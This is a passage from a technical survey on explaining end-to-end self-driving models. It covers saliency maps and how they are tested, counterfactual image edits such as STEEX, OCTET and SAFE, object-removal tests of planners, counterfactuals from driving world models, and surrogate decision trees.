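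Even if that is right, the proof ends at the last convolutional layer, and PilotNet has three more layers between there and the steering output. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that the method ignores the fully connected layers and so may not show what contributes to the output. For the same reason, an engineer can't choose which output to explain. If PilotNet had a second output for braking, its map would be identical to the one for steering.

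### Tests on early driving models

The first driving studies to use saliency maps followed up with interventions. In the 2017 shift test on PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues selected the pixels where the VisualBackProp map exceeded a threshold, then enlarged those regions by 30 pixels because each position in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. They shifted the enlarged regions by different amounts and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images for each shift. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image.

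This is good evidence that the marked regions contained most of what PilotNet used for steering, but weaker evidence that the map was precise. The study had no control regions of the same size, and it does not report how much of the image the enlarged regions covered. A map that marked the whole road surface might also have passed the test.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used an intervention to correct their steering model's attention map. The model had a built-in attention layer that gave a weight to each of 200 positions in the image. They drew 500 random points, placing more where attention was high, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. They found that 62 per cent of the blobs in one dataset and 58 per cent in another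 had no causal effect, and deleted those blobs from the map.

So more than half of what a viewer would have taken for the model's reasons was irrelevant to its steering. The exact share depends on the test. Blacking out a patch produces an unnatural image, and deleting blobs one at a time would discard both lane lines if the model can steer by either one. A test that measures the loss of accuracy instead of the change in steering would also hide misleading regions from an auditor. Removing such a region would improve the steering, so the test would find no loss of accuracy and leave the region off the map.

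*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) describes a network that predicts six quantities, including whether there is a red light, whether the car must make an emergency stop and how far away the next vehicle is. A conventional controller then uses these to steer and brake. Sauer and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for individual quantities. They argued that a single throttle output would be much harder to interpret because it combines the effects of speed limits, lights, cars and pedestrians.

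In one simulated scene, the emergency-stop map was bright over a pedestrian's shadow before the pedestrian came into view. In another, it covered a pedestrian's lower body. The red-light map marked the edges of the road and the roadside structures where lights usually stand. These three images were hand-picked and no intervention tested what the maps showed, so they can only suggest hypotheses about the network. The approach also requires a model that predicts quantities such as emergency stops and red lights, and many end-to-end models don't.

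### Transformer planners

For transformer planners, which VisualBackProp doesn't suit, an engineer can overlay the attention weights on the camera images. A typical planner has a set of internal queries that read from a memory of image features, and the weights determine how much each query reads from each memory cell.

*VLG-Drive* (2026) tests such a map with an intervention inside the network. Its planner reads a grid of 17 by 30 cells for each of three cameras. In scenes with a command to turn left, 36.9 per cent of the planner's attention went to the front-left camera and 23.6 per cent to the front-right. With a command to turn right, the front-right camera received more than the front-left. The cells along the recorded path made up about 2 per cent of the grid but received about 13 per cent of the attention.

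The developers then replaced the 5 per cent of cells with the most attention with the same camera's average feature, in every layer of the planner. This moved the planned positions by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the least attended 5 per cent moved them by 0.0009 metres. This design is better than the PilotNet shift test in one respect, because the control replaced as many cells as the main test. An average feature also differs less from the network's usual features than a black patch does from a normal camera image.

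But the test used only twelve scenes, and it identified memory cells rather than image regions. The networks that fill the memory mix information from across the image before storing it, so a cell that lies over the lead car may also hold information about the traffic light, and attention in the final stage can't separate the two.

Other methods try to trace the output back to the pixels. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers, and AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to attention layers. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares its own method with these two, raw attention, Grad-CAM and others on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Its method did as well as the others or better. On one dataset, after removal of the top 5 per cent of pixels, its deletion score was 5.46 per cent lower (better) than the second-best method's.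 However, the test concerned text about photographs, and the methods may rank differently for planned trajectories.

XPeng applied integrated gradients to its planner's trajectories to check whether a compressed image encoder used the same regions as the full one. *TuringPAI* compares the resulting maps only by eye. Perturbation methods are much slower, but they don't require interpreting attention, because they measure how the plan itself changes when parts of the image are altered.

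### Randomising the model's weights

All these methods produce a map even when something has gone wrong, and a map that outlines the cars and lanes looks sensible either way. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check. They replace the trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first, and make a new map after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially. If the map of the randomized network still shows the same neat outline of the lead car, the method has failed.

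On image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map to get sharper detail. The maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

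With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the multiplication by the input image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation, because its maps were sensitive to the randomised weights when that multiplication was left out. An engineer should therefore compare signed values numerically and not rely on how the maps look.

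VisualBackProp fails the first stages of this check because it never uses the network's fully connected layers. Randomising those three layers in PilotNet would make its steering meaningless but leave the map unchanged.

In a second version of the check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. For a driving model, the engineer would shuffle the steering angles among the recorded frames. If the maps still picked out the lane edges, they would not explain what the model had learned about steering.

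Passing the check is weak evidence for a method, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Failing is not conclusive either, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). In an ordinary photograph, the object to be recognised is also the most prominent thing in the image, so the maps of a trained and a random network may look alike. The study used images with two objects and trained separate models to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation also passed in this setting, marking the object that determined the answer. Road scenes have the same ambiguity as ordinary photographs, since lane lines and cars are relevant to driving and also have many strong edges.

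### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the deletion score as the area under the curve of the model's output against k, the number of top-ranked pixels set to a baseline value. The test increases k until the image is empty. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the top-ranked pixels first. A good map gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area. A map fails if its curves are no better than those for pixels in random order.

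These scores assume an output that falls towards zero as evidence disappears, like the probability of a class. Removing a lane edge, however, can swing the steering left or right, so the engineer should record the size of the change from the original output. Dividing by the original output is a common way to make images comparable, but it fails on a straight road, where that output is close to zero. *Beyond aggregate scores* has a similar problem with insertion, and it leaves out any image where the original and the blank image give nearly the same output.

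Deletion also shares occlusion's basic weakness, which is that the model may react to the erased patches themselves. The map can then score well even if the erased content didn't matter. To fill the gaps better, the ROAD metric replaces each deleted pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vehicle AI, prefers ROAD to deletion and insertion because it avoids this problem. The filled-in image still doesn't show a plausible street, and producing one would require realistic scene editing.

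### Removing pixels and retraining

Removal with retraining, known as ROAR, deals with the unrealistic images created by hiding pixels by training a new model on them. As Zablocki and colleagues describe it, the engineer hides the most salient pixels in every training and test image, then trains the new model. If the saliency map found the important pixels, the new model should do badly. The map has failed if the new model does as well as one trained with random pixels hidden.

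ROAR requires training a new driving model for every method and every amount of removal, and it tests these new models rather than the one on the road. Suppose the frozen model stops only for lead cars and the map correctly marks them. With the lead cars hidden, a new model can learn to use the traffic light and stop just as reliably. ROAR would then reject a correct map. The reverse error, in which the new model infers from a car-shaped hole that a car was there, is harder to notice.

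### Comparing methods with each other

An engineer can also run several methods and check whether they agree, for example by ranking the regions in each map and correlating the ranks. Bojarski and colleagues cited the similarity between VisualBackProp and LRP maps in support of VisualBackProp. Two methods would fail this check if one map ranked the lead car first and the other ranked it last.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as they do with the shadow in the worked example. Two methods that both highlight strong edges will produce similar maps for any image, so agreement does not prove that the maps are correct. Zablocki and colleagues conclude in their survey that it is not obvious which of several conflicting maps is correct. They also cite work in which small changes to an image moved the bright regions away from the important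 objects while the predicted class stayed the same. It is therefore worth testing whether a method still produces a similar map when the engineer adds slight noise to the image.

### How the methods compare on driving models

*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares four methods on three driving models. The models take two consecutive images and predict whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are each available. The data were 500 short clips labelled for all three actions. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM give values to pixels. The fourth method covers up one object at a time, such as a vehicle, lane or traffic light, and gives the whole object a value.

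To test faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues masked the most important areas, from 1 to 60 per cent of the image, and measured how similar the predictions were to the originals. The table gives the area under each similarity curve. Lower values mean that masking changed the predictions more.

| Driving model | Object occlusion | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
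| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

Object occlusion came first on every model, but the test favours it. The method ranks objects by how much the prediction changes when they are covered, and the test also measures how much the prediction changes when areas are covered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this similarity. Masks of equal area can also remove different amounts of information, because a mask over a whole car removes the car, while a scatter of masked pixels may leave it recognisable.

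The comparison among the three pixel methods is fairer, and it shows that their ranking depends on the model. Grad-CAM was the best on the 3D-CNN and the worst on LRCN-50. Integrated gradients were clearly ahead on two models and about level with the others on the third. An engineer therefore can't assume that a published ranking will hold for a new planner.

Five licensed drivers also rated how persuasive the maps were on a scale from 1 to 5. Object maps scored between 3.52 and 4.20, and no pixel method scored above 3.43. Among the pixel methods, the raters preferred plain gradients on all three models, although gradients had the worst faithfulness score on two of them. The differences in rating are small, but they don't support the idea that people can recognise the more faithful map by looking.

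A later audit, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026), found a problem with the masking scores, though in a pedestrian detector rather than a driving model. It explained 300 detections from each of two sets of road video, mainly with D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, using 2,000 random masks per map. The explanations appeared to be worst for the most confident detections. In one dataset, the deletion area rose from 0.083 for the least confident third to 0.200 for the most confident.

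Most of that pattern came from how the deletion score is calculated. A deletion curve starts at the strength of the original detection, so a weak detection has little area under its curve whatever the map looks like. Florez-Zela found correlations of 0.70 and 0.82 between detection strength and deletion area in the two datasets. Among detections of similar, moderate strength, scores were still 0.034 to 0.048 worse in one dataset than in the other. Maps can therefore be less faithful in one city or camera set-up than in another, even when the model is the same.

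The same problem arises when comparing braking decisions. Maps of gentle braking would seem more faithful than maps of hard braking because their curves start lower. Comparing stops with a similar braking output avoids this. Reporting each map's score next to the score of a random map for the same image also helps.

### Predicting a model's errors from its maps

Saliency maps can be useful without a person looking at them. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network with PilotNet's design on 54,000 front-camera images and made a VisualBackProp map of each image. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict the first one's steering error from the map alone. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe, and intended a prediction of such an error to trigger a warning for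 the driver to take over.

| Steering angle | Unsafe errors caught from maps | Unsafe errors caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most at small steering angles and made no difference at the largest. Mohseni and colleagues report only the share of errors caught, not the number of false alarms. A system that raised the alarm on every frame would catch 100 per cent of errors, so the table doesn't show whether false alarms would be too frequent for a driver to tolerate. The experiment did not test adverse conditions, and Mohseni and colleagues left rain and fog to future work, although Zablocki and colleagues summarise the result as holding especially in adverse conditions.

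The experiment also doesn't depend on the maps being faithful. A VisualBackProp map summarizes the network's activations, and unusual activations can accompany an error whether or not the bright regions caused it. An engineer using the maps this way can judge them by how well they predict errors on new drives, which is much easier to measure than whether they explain those errors.

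## Finding a scene change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation can show whether the model at the junction would have driven on if the light had been green or the lane empty. A saliency map can show only that the model responded to the light and the lead car. Some counterfactual methods search automatically for an altered scene that reverses the decision, while others test a change the engineer has chosen, such as deleting the lead car.

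### The search as an optimisation problem

The usual formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were concerned with automated decisions about people. Given an input x, a frozen model f and a different output y′, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

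The first term is large when the model's output is far from y′, and d measures how much the input has changed. In practice, a program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each variable's absolute change by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few variables. They also require x′ to be realistic, which they consider at least as important as keeping it close to x.

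Suppose a model drives on whenever

1 − 0.8r − 0.8c

is positive, where r is 1 if the light is red and c is 1 if there is a car in front.

| Red light (r) | Lead car (c) | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | Stop |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Go |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Go |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Go |

At the red light behind the lead car, the value is −0.6 and the model stops. Removing either the red light or the car raises the value to 0.2 and the model drives on, so both changes are minimal counterfactuals. Removing the car shows that the model runs a red light when no car is ahead, which is a clear fault. The result of removing the red light is harder to judge, because driving on at a green light is right if the car in front is pulling away and wrong if it is still stationary.

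The gradient is −0.8 for both inputs, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same two values. From these numbers, an engineer would learn that the light and the car count equally against driving on, but not that neither is enough on its own to make the model stop.

The choice of d matters once r and c can take values in between, as they can when an image generator fades a car or dims a light. The model drives on when r + c falls below 1.25, so their sum must fall by just over 0.75. If d adds up absolute changes, it is about 0.75 whether the light, the car or both change. If d adds up squared changes, it is about 0.56 when only one input changes, but only 0.28 when each falls by 0.375. The optimiser would then produce a partly faded car under a dimmed red light, and the engineer would not discover that changing one of them was enough.

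A counterfactual also doesn't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on it. In the driving example, a search that returned only the counterfactual without the car would not reveal the effect of the light, which has just as much weight.

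### Why searching pixel by pixel fails

A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels contains 393,216 numbers, and an optimiser can adjust all of them. If it changes each number by a tiny amount ε in the direction that favours driving on, the output shifts by approximately

ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|,

where gᵢ is the gradient for number i. With so many terms, the sum can be large enough to reverse the decision even when ε is too small for anyone to see. The result is an adversarial perturbation: the new image looks the same as the old one, with the same red light and the same car, but the model now drives on.

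Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also find that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the changes mean. The perturbed image does show that this pattern of faint noise makes the model go, but an engineer can't turn the pattern into a statement about lights or cars.

The usual solution is to search only among images that a generator can draw. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. If G is the generator, M the driving model and z₀ the code that reproduces the original image, the problem becomes

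z* = arg min L(M(G(z)), y′) + λ d(z, z₀),

where L is large when the model does not make decision y′. Here λ is a fixed weight on the size of the change. The code has far fewer numbers than the image, and each affects something larger, such as the colour of a car, so the optimiser can no longer adjust individual pixels. The drawback is that the search can find only causes that the generator is able to draw. If the generator draws traffic lights as grey smudges, no search through its codes will reveal that the model responds to their colour.

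### STEEX changes the appearance of regions

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, applied this idea to busy street scenes. Their method works as follows:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 20 categories, such as road, car or traffic light.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each category in the image with a separate code, z_c.
3. An optimiser adjusts the codes for 100 steps to minimise −log p(y′) + 0.3 Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖², where p(y′) is the probability that the driving model gives to the other decision and z_c⁰ is the original code.
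4. A generator draws the new image from the adjusted codes and the original label map.

Since the label map stays the same, every object keeps its place and outline. The engineer can also restrict the optimiser to certain categories, which helps when an unrestricted search changes several things at once.

In one scene, the model stopped at a red light behind a stationary car. The unrestricted search turned the light green and switched off the car's brake lights, so it was unclear whether both changes were necessary. Jacob and colleagues then let the optimiser change only the traffic light. That was enough to make the model choose to move forward, although the stopped car still blocked the way with its brake lights on. This is an obvious fault, and it matches the third row of the table above.

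When they allowed only the buildings to change, they also found an effect that few engineers would have thought to test: a green gleam on a façade could make the model go, and a red one could make it stop. The model had apparently learned to respond to patches of red and green light whether or not they belonged to a traffic light.

STEEX's design limits it in two ways. It can't move, add or remove anything, so it can't test an empty lane. It also has only one code per category, so it tends to change every car in the scene even when only one matters.

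### OCTET can also move objects

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the label map with 40 movable "blobs". Each blob is an ellipse with layout parameters φₖ (position, size, shape and angle) and a separate appearance code ψₖ. The generator learns without labels to draw roughly one element of the scene for each blob. The optimiser can move objects, remove them by reducing a blob's size to zero or below, and add them by activating unused blobs.

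Before it searches for edits, OCTET has to find blobs that reproduce the original photograph. An encoder makes a first guess, and an optimiser refines it until the redrawn image looks like the photograph and produces similar activations inside the driving model. The activations matter because the redrawn image has to lead to the original decision. Otherwise, the engineer couldn't attribute a changed decision to the edits.

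The search then uses the distance

d = Σₖ (‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁),

which adds up absolute changes so that most blobs stay as they were. The engineer can restrict the search to positions, to appearance or to chosen objects.

OCTET moved parked cars on the left side closer, which reversed a model's judgment about whether the car could go left. When Zemni and colleagues let OCTET change only the road, it painted a double line there instead. In another scene, the model didn't choose to stop, although the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. It chose to stop when OCTET moved that car closer and made its brake lights clearer, and also when OCTET added brake lights to another vehicle. Zemni and colleagues had not expected the effect of the other vehicle's lights and thought it worth investigating. In their user study, people who had seen OCTET's images were better at predicting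 the model's decisions.

More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually refining random noise. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) describes one that uses a separate code for each object, because earlier methods often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

### SAFE edits where a saliency map is bright

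In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) objected that methods like STEEX rely on the user to choose what may change, and so can miss a smaller change elsewhere. They instead guide the edit with a Grad-CAM map of the driving model. Their generator takes the image, the map and the target decision, and produces the altered image in one pass, without a new search for each scene.

Several terms in the training loss shape what the generator does. It has to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones and that lead to the target decision. It also has to be able to turn each altered image back into the original. The new term is

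‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁,

where s is the saliency map, with values from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel costs nothing where the map is brightest and most where it is dark.

In one example, SAFE changed the model's decision from stop to go by fading out the vehicle in front. In another, it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle, and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to focus on relevant features. But with three changes at once, the engineer can't tell which of them were needed to change the decision.

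Any error in the saliency map also carries over to the explanation. If Grad-CAM assigns low saliency to a red light, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it, even if the light caused the car to stop. SAFE's edits therefore aren't independent evidence that the saliency map is correct.

### Judging a counterfactual

Researchers usually report how often the altered image produces the target decision, how realistic it looks and how much it differs from the original. They often measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. They may measure the size of a change with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in such a network.

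STEEX reached the target decision in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. Its FID on street scenes was 58.8, better than the 141.6 of an earlier method, and between 21.9 and 26.8 on high-quality portraits of faces, which are easier to generate. A success rate means little unless the size of the changes is also reported, because allowing larger changes can raise it. For the decision to go left, OCTET's success rate ranged from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the weight λ that Zemni and colleagues gave to keeping the change small.

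Samadi and colleagues report an FID of 28.5 for SAFE, against 61.4 for STEEX and 55.0 for OCTET. But they took the other two scores from published papers, which used images twice as tall in pixels and explained a different model, so the scores don't show that SAFE draws better images under equal conditions. In a fairer comparison, with two other generators that Samadi and colleagues trained themselves, SAFE reached the target decision 94 per cent of the time and the others about 55 per cent.

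A high success rate means that most of the altered images change the decision when the model is run on them, but it doesn't show which part of the alteration was responsible. If the alteration turned a red light green and removed a car's brake lights, an engineer can restore the red light alone, then the brake lights alone, and run the model each time. With k separate changes there are 2ᵏ combinations, so testing them all is manageable for two or three changes.

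All of these results come from simplified models. STEEX, OCTET and SAFE mainly explained classifiers that look at one image and answer questions such as "can the car move forward?", and those answers did not control a car. A full planner produces a trajectory, which has no natural opposite. To search for a counterfactual, the engineer would have to define a yes-or-no condition, such as "covers at least ten metres in the next six seconds". The generator would also have to produce consistent images for every camera and moment the planner uses.

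### Removing an object directly

An engineer who suspects that a particular object affects the decision can delete that object rather than search for a change. Waymo did this by hand with ChauffeurNet, its 2018 planner. ChauffeurNet receives a top-down drawing of the road and the other road users instead of camera images, so Waymo could delete an object without leaving a trace and see whether the planned path changed.

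Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, automated the process for video. They define a risky object as one that influences the driver's behaviour, whether or not a collision is likely. A follow-up, *DROID* (2021), describes the search. A model takes a video as input and gives confidence scores for "go" and "stop". If the model predicts a stop, the program masks one tracked object in every frame and runs the model again. It repeats this for each object, then selects the one whose removal raises the "go" score the most. On recordings from the Honda Research Institute, Li and colleagues' method identified risky objects 7.5 per cent better on average than a strong baseline.

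The search always selects some object, even if the true cause was a red light that is not on its list. An engineer should therefore check whether removing the selected object reverses the decision. As with occlusion, removing one object at a time can miss redundant causes, such as two pedestrians crossing together. Removing objects in pairs would reveal these causes, but a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs. The model in these studies predicts what a human driver does, so what causes it to predict a stop may differ from the driver's reason for stopping.

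Removing an object is cleaner in a simulator, which can rerun the same scene without that object. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this in CARLA with PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of objects as input. The paper measures how removing each object in turn changes the driving, and uses the results as a reference for testing whether attention weights identify the objects that matter. The edit is exact because PlanT 2.0 has no image to repair, whereas an engineer working with a camera-based planner has to fill the space where the object was.

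### Editing camera images for full planners

General image editors can now make such changes from a written instruction. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used one to edit the input images of a planner that chooses among 50 candidate trajectories. An object detector lists what is in the scene, and a vision-language model writes a suitable edit instruction, for instance adding a pedestrian only where there is a crossing. The car's recorded motion and route stay the same, so any change in the plan comes from the image. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

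These edits don't solve the optimisation problem at the start of this section, because nobody searches for the smallest change. The engineer chooses a change and measures its effect. The method can therefore test a suspicion about the lead car, but it is unlikely to reveal something unexpected like STEEX's coloured façades. Its advantage is that it needs only the planner's inputs and outputs.

Other studies apply the same approach to many scenes. *SparseWAM* (2026) uses 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes: removing the lead vehicle, inserting a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding heavy rain. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes every detected object in turn to study vision-language-action models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object mentioned in a model's written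 reasoning.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of full planners so far. They took 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, removed the pedestrian and compared the plans of six publicly released planners, including DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5. Because the recorded car was stationary in most scenes and had no need to react, they also gave the planners a speed of 4 or 8 metres per second.

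This gave 4,428 combinations of planner, scene and speed. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be, so seeing the pedestrian should make a difference. The planner's original plan differed by at least half a metre and kept at least half a metre more distance from the pedestrian in only 15 of these 787 cases (1.9 per cent). So in nearly all of these cases, the planners did not respond usefully to a person in their path.

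The exact figure calls for some caution. The plans covered only 2.5 seconds and the test was open-loop, so a planner that would have braked a moment later got no credit. Planners that use several past frames also received images from a stationary car together with a speed of 8 metres per second, a combination that would never occur on the road. But at the recorded speeds alone, the planners avoided the pedestrian in 1 of 53 relevant cases, about the same rate.

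### What can go wrong with an edit

*SparseWAM* warns that image editing "can fail silently". The edit may leave part of the target object in the image, alter other vehicles or the shape of the road, or add visible flaws. If part of the lead car remains and the planner still stops, an engineer might wrongly conclude that the car didn't matter. If the edit removes the lead car but also blurs the traffic light, the engineer might think that removing the car changed the planner's decision when blurring the light did.

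*What Do They See?* argues that photorealistic editing allows changes in the output to be read as responses to the removed object and not to flaws in the image. Realistic images make this reading more likely to be correct, but it still needs checking. Yang, Huang and colleagues ran a separate object detector on their images, and it found the pedestrian in all the originals and in 8.5 per cent of the edited versions. They also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road to measure how much the filling-in alone affected the plans. It changed them 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did.

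The other control was to darken the images to imitate night. On average, this moved every planner's path further than removing the pedestrian did. Without that comparison, an engineer might have taken any movement of the path as a response to the pedestrian. Some change of plan in the dark may be reasonable, since a careful driver might slow down, but three of the six planners chose to drive faster, DiffusionDrive by 37 per cent.

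Even a technically perfect edit can also produce a scene that makes no causal sense. Suppose an editor turns the red light green but leaves the cross traffic moving through the junction. If the planner stays stopped, it may be responding correctly to the cross traffic, so the result doesn't show that it ignores the light.

The car's own motion causes a similar problem. If the engineer removes the lead car after the driving model has stopped, the recorded speed is still zero. A model with the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues described may stay stopped just because of that zero speed. The engineer can avoid this by editing a frame from the approach to the junction, when the car is still moving and the model could either brake or keep going.

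### Can driving world models produce true counterfactuals?

Editing a frame shows how the plan changes, but not what would have happened next. A driving world model seems to provide that. This network takes a short video and a planned path, and generates video of what the car's camera would record along that path. Several such models, including Vista and Drive-WM, can generate counterfactuals, according to their developers.

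Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual way of running these models does not show what would have happened in a particular recorded drive. Suppose a car is waiting in a side street, and cars in that position pull out one time in ten. In the recorded drive, this one did. An investigator wants to know what would have happened if the self-driving car had braked earlier. The world model receives the new path and the video up to the decision, but not the rest of the recording. Even a perfect model would therefore show the other car pulling out in only a tenth of its videos, whereas in a true counterfactual it would pull out every time, because it did so in the recorded drive.

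In symbols, the usual method samples from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the video that follows, H the shared history and a′ the new action. The counterfactual is

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺),

where F⁺ is the rest of the recording. Computing it takes three steps, which come from the causal theory of Judea Pearl. The investigator uses the whole recording to infer the state of the world in that episode, replaces the action, and then predicts what follows from the same state. World models normally skip the first step.

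Nobody can film what would have happened on a real road if a car had acted differently, so Zhang, Cui and colleagues built 186 test cases in the CARLA simulator. They ran each case once with the original action and once with the new one, while the other vehicles followed the same script. A third run used the new action but left out the event, such as a car pulling out. They scored each generated video by its similarity to the second and third runs. A score of 1 means the video matched the second run, which is the true counterfactual, and 0 means it matched the third.

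| World model | Usual method | With evidence from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With the usual method, both models produced videos closer to the version in which the event never happened. These videos could still look fluent, so a viewer would have had no reason to suspect that a vehicle was missing.

The improved method leaves the world models unchanged. It estimates the distance of each pixel in the recording, places the pixels in three-dimensional space and projects them into the view from the camera's new position. The world model then fills in whatever the original camera could not see. Most of the gain came from the projection, which alone raised Vista's score from 0.38 to 0.68. The remaining steps mainly made its images look better.

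In a control experiment, Zhang, Cui and colleagues used evidence from a different recording with a similar event, and the scores were still 0.62 and 0.64. A high score on its own therefore shows that a video contains the right kind of event, but not that it shows the right episode. A separate measure of visual difference from the true counterfactual did detect the mismatch. Both world models were also given simulated images, which differ from the video they were trained on, and this may have lowered their scores with the usual method.

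World models run in the usual way can still be used to explore what could happen if a planner braked late at junctions like this one. For a claim about one recorded crash, the investigator needs to supply the rest of the recording, and even then the method only suits short periods. The test videos covered one second after the change of action, and the other vehicles never reacted to the change. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slowing car would keep walking in the generated video, because the pedestrian kept walking in the recording.

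## Summarising a model's general behaviour

A counterfactual can show that a model would have driven through one red light if the lane ahead had been empty, but not whether it would do the same at other junctions. An engineer who wants a global explanation, one that covers the model's general behaviour, can train a readable model to imitate the original, summarise many counterfactuals in words, or trace the behaviour back to the training data. None of these involves interpreting the network's internal values.

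### Training a readable copy

A surrogate model is usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action such as "stop". The engineer builds one in four steps:

1. Collect many driving scenes and describe each with readable features, such as the colour of the light and the distance to the car ahead.
2. Run the driving model on every scene and record its action.
3. Train a tree to predict the recorded action from the features.
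4. Measure how often the tree and the driving model agree on a separate set of scenes.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) gives formulas for the last two steps, although its agents are not cars. Training looks for the tree

T* = arg min Σᵢ 1[T(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

among all trees up to a chosen depth. Here xᵢ stands for the features of scene i, yᵢ is the original model's action, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The agreement score is the share of matches among N new scenes:

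agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[T(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

For continuous outputs such as steering, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses mean squared error to measure how closely a surrogate decision tree matches the model. Minimising this error can produce a tree that steers in a way the model never does. Suppose a model passes a parked lorry on the left in half the scenes and on the right in the other half, and the features don't show which side is free. The tree with the smallest squared error predicts the average of the two steering angles, which would steer the car into the lorry.

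A tree also needs inputs that a person can understand. A question about the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing, so for a camera-based model the engineer has to get these inputs from an object detector or a simulator. If the engineer leaves out the colour of the traffic light, the tree cannot use it to explain the model's behaviour.

### Surrogates of driving agents

The 2021 survey found no surrogates of driving models, although *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already distilled decision trees from a simulated car-racing agent. Distilling means training a simpler model on a larger model's outputs. The paper measured agreement, driving performance and the number of parameters separately, since a tree can do well on one measure and badly on another.

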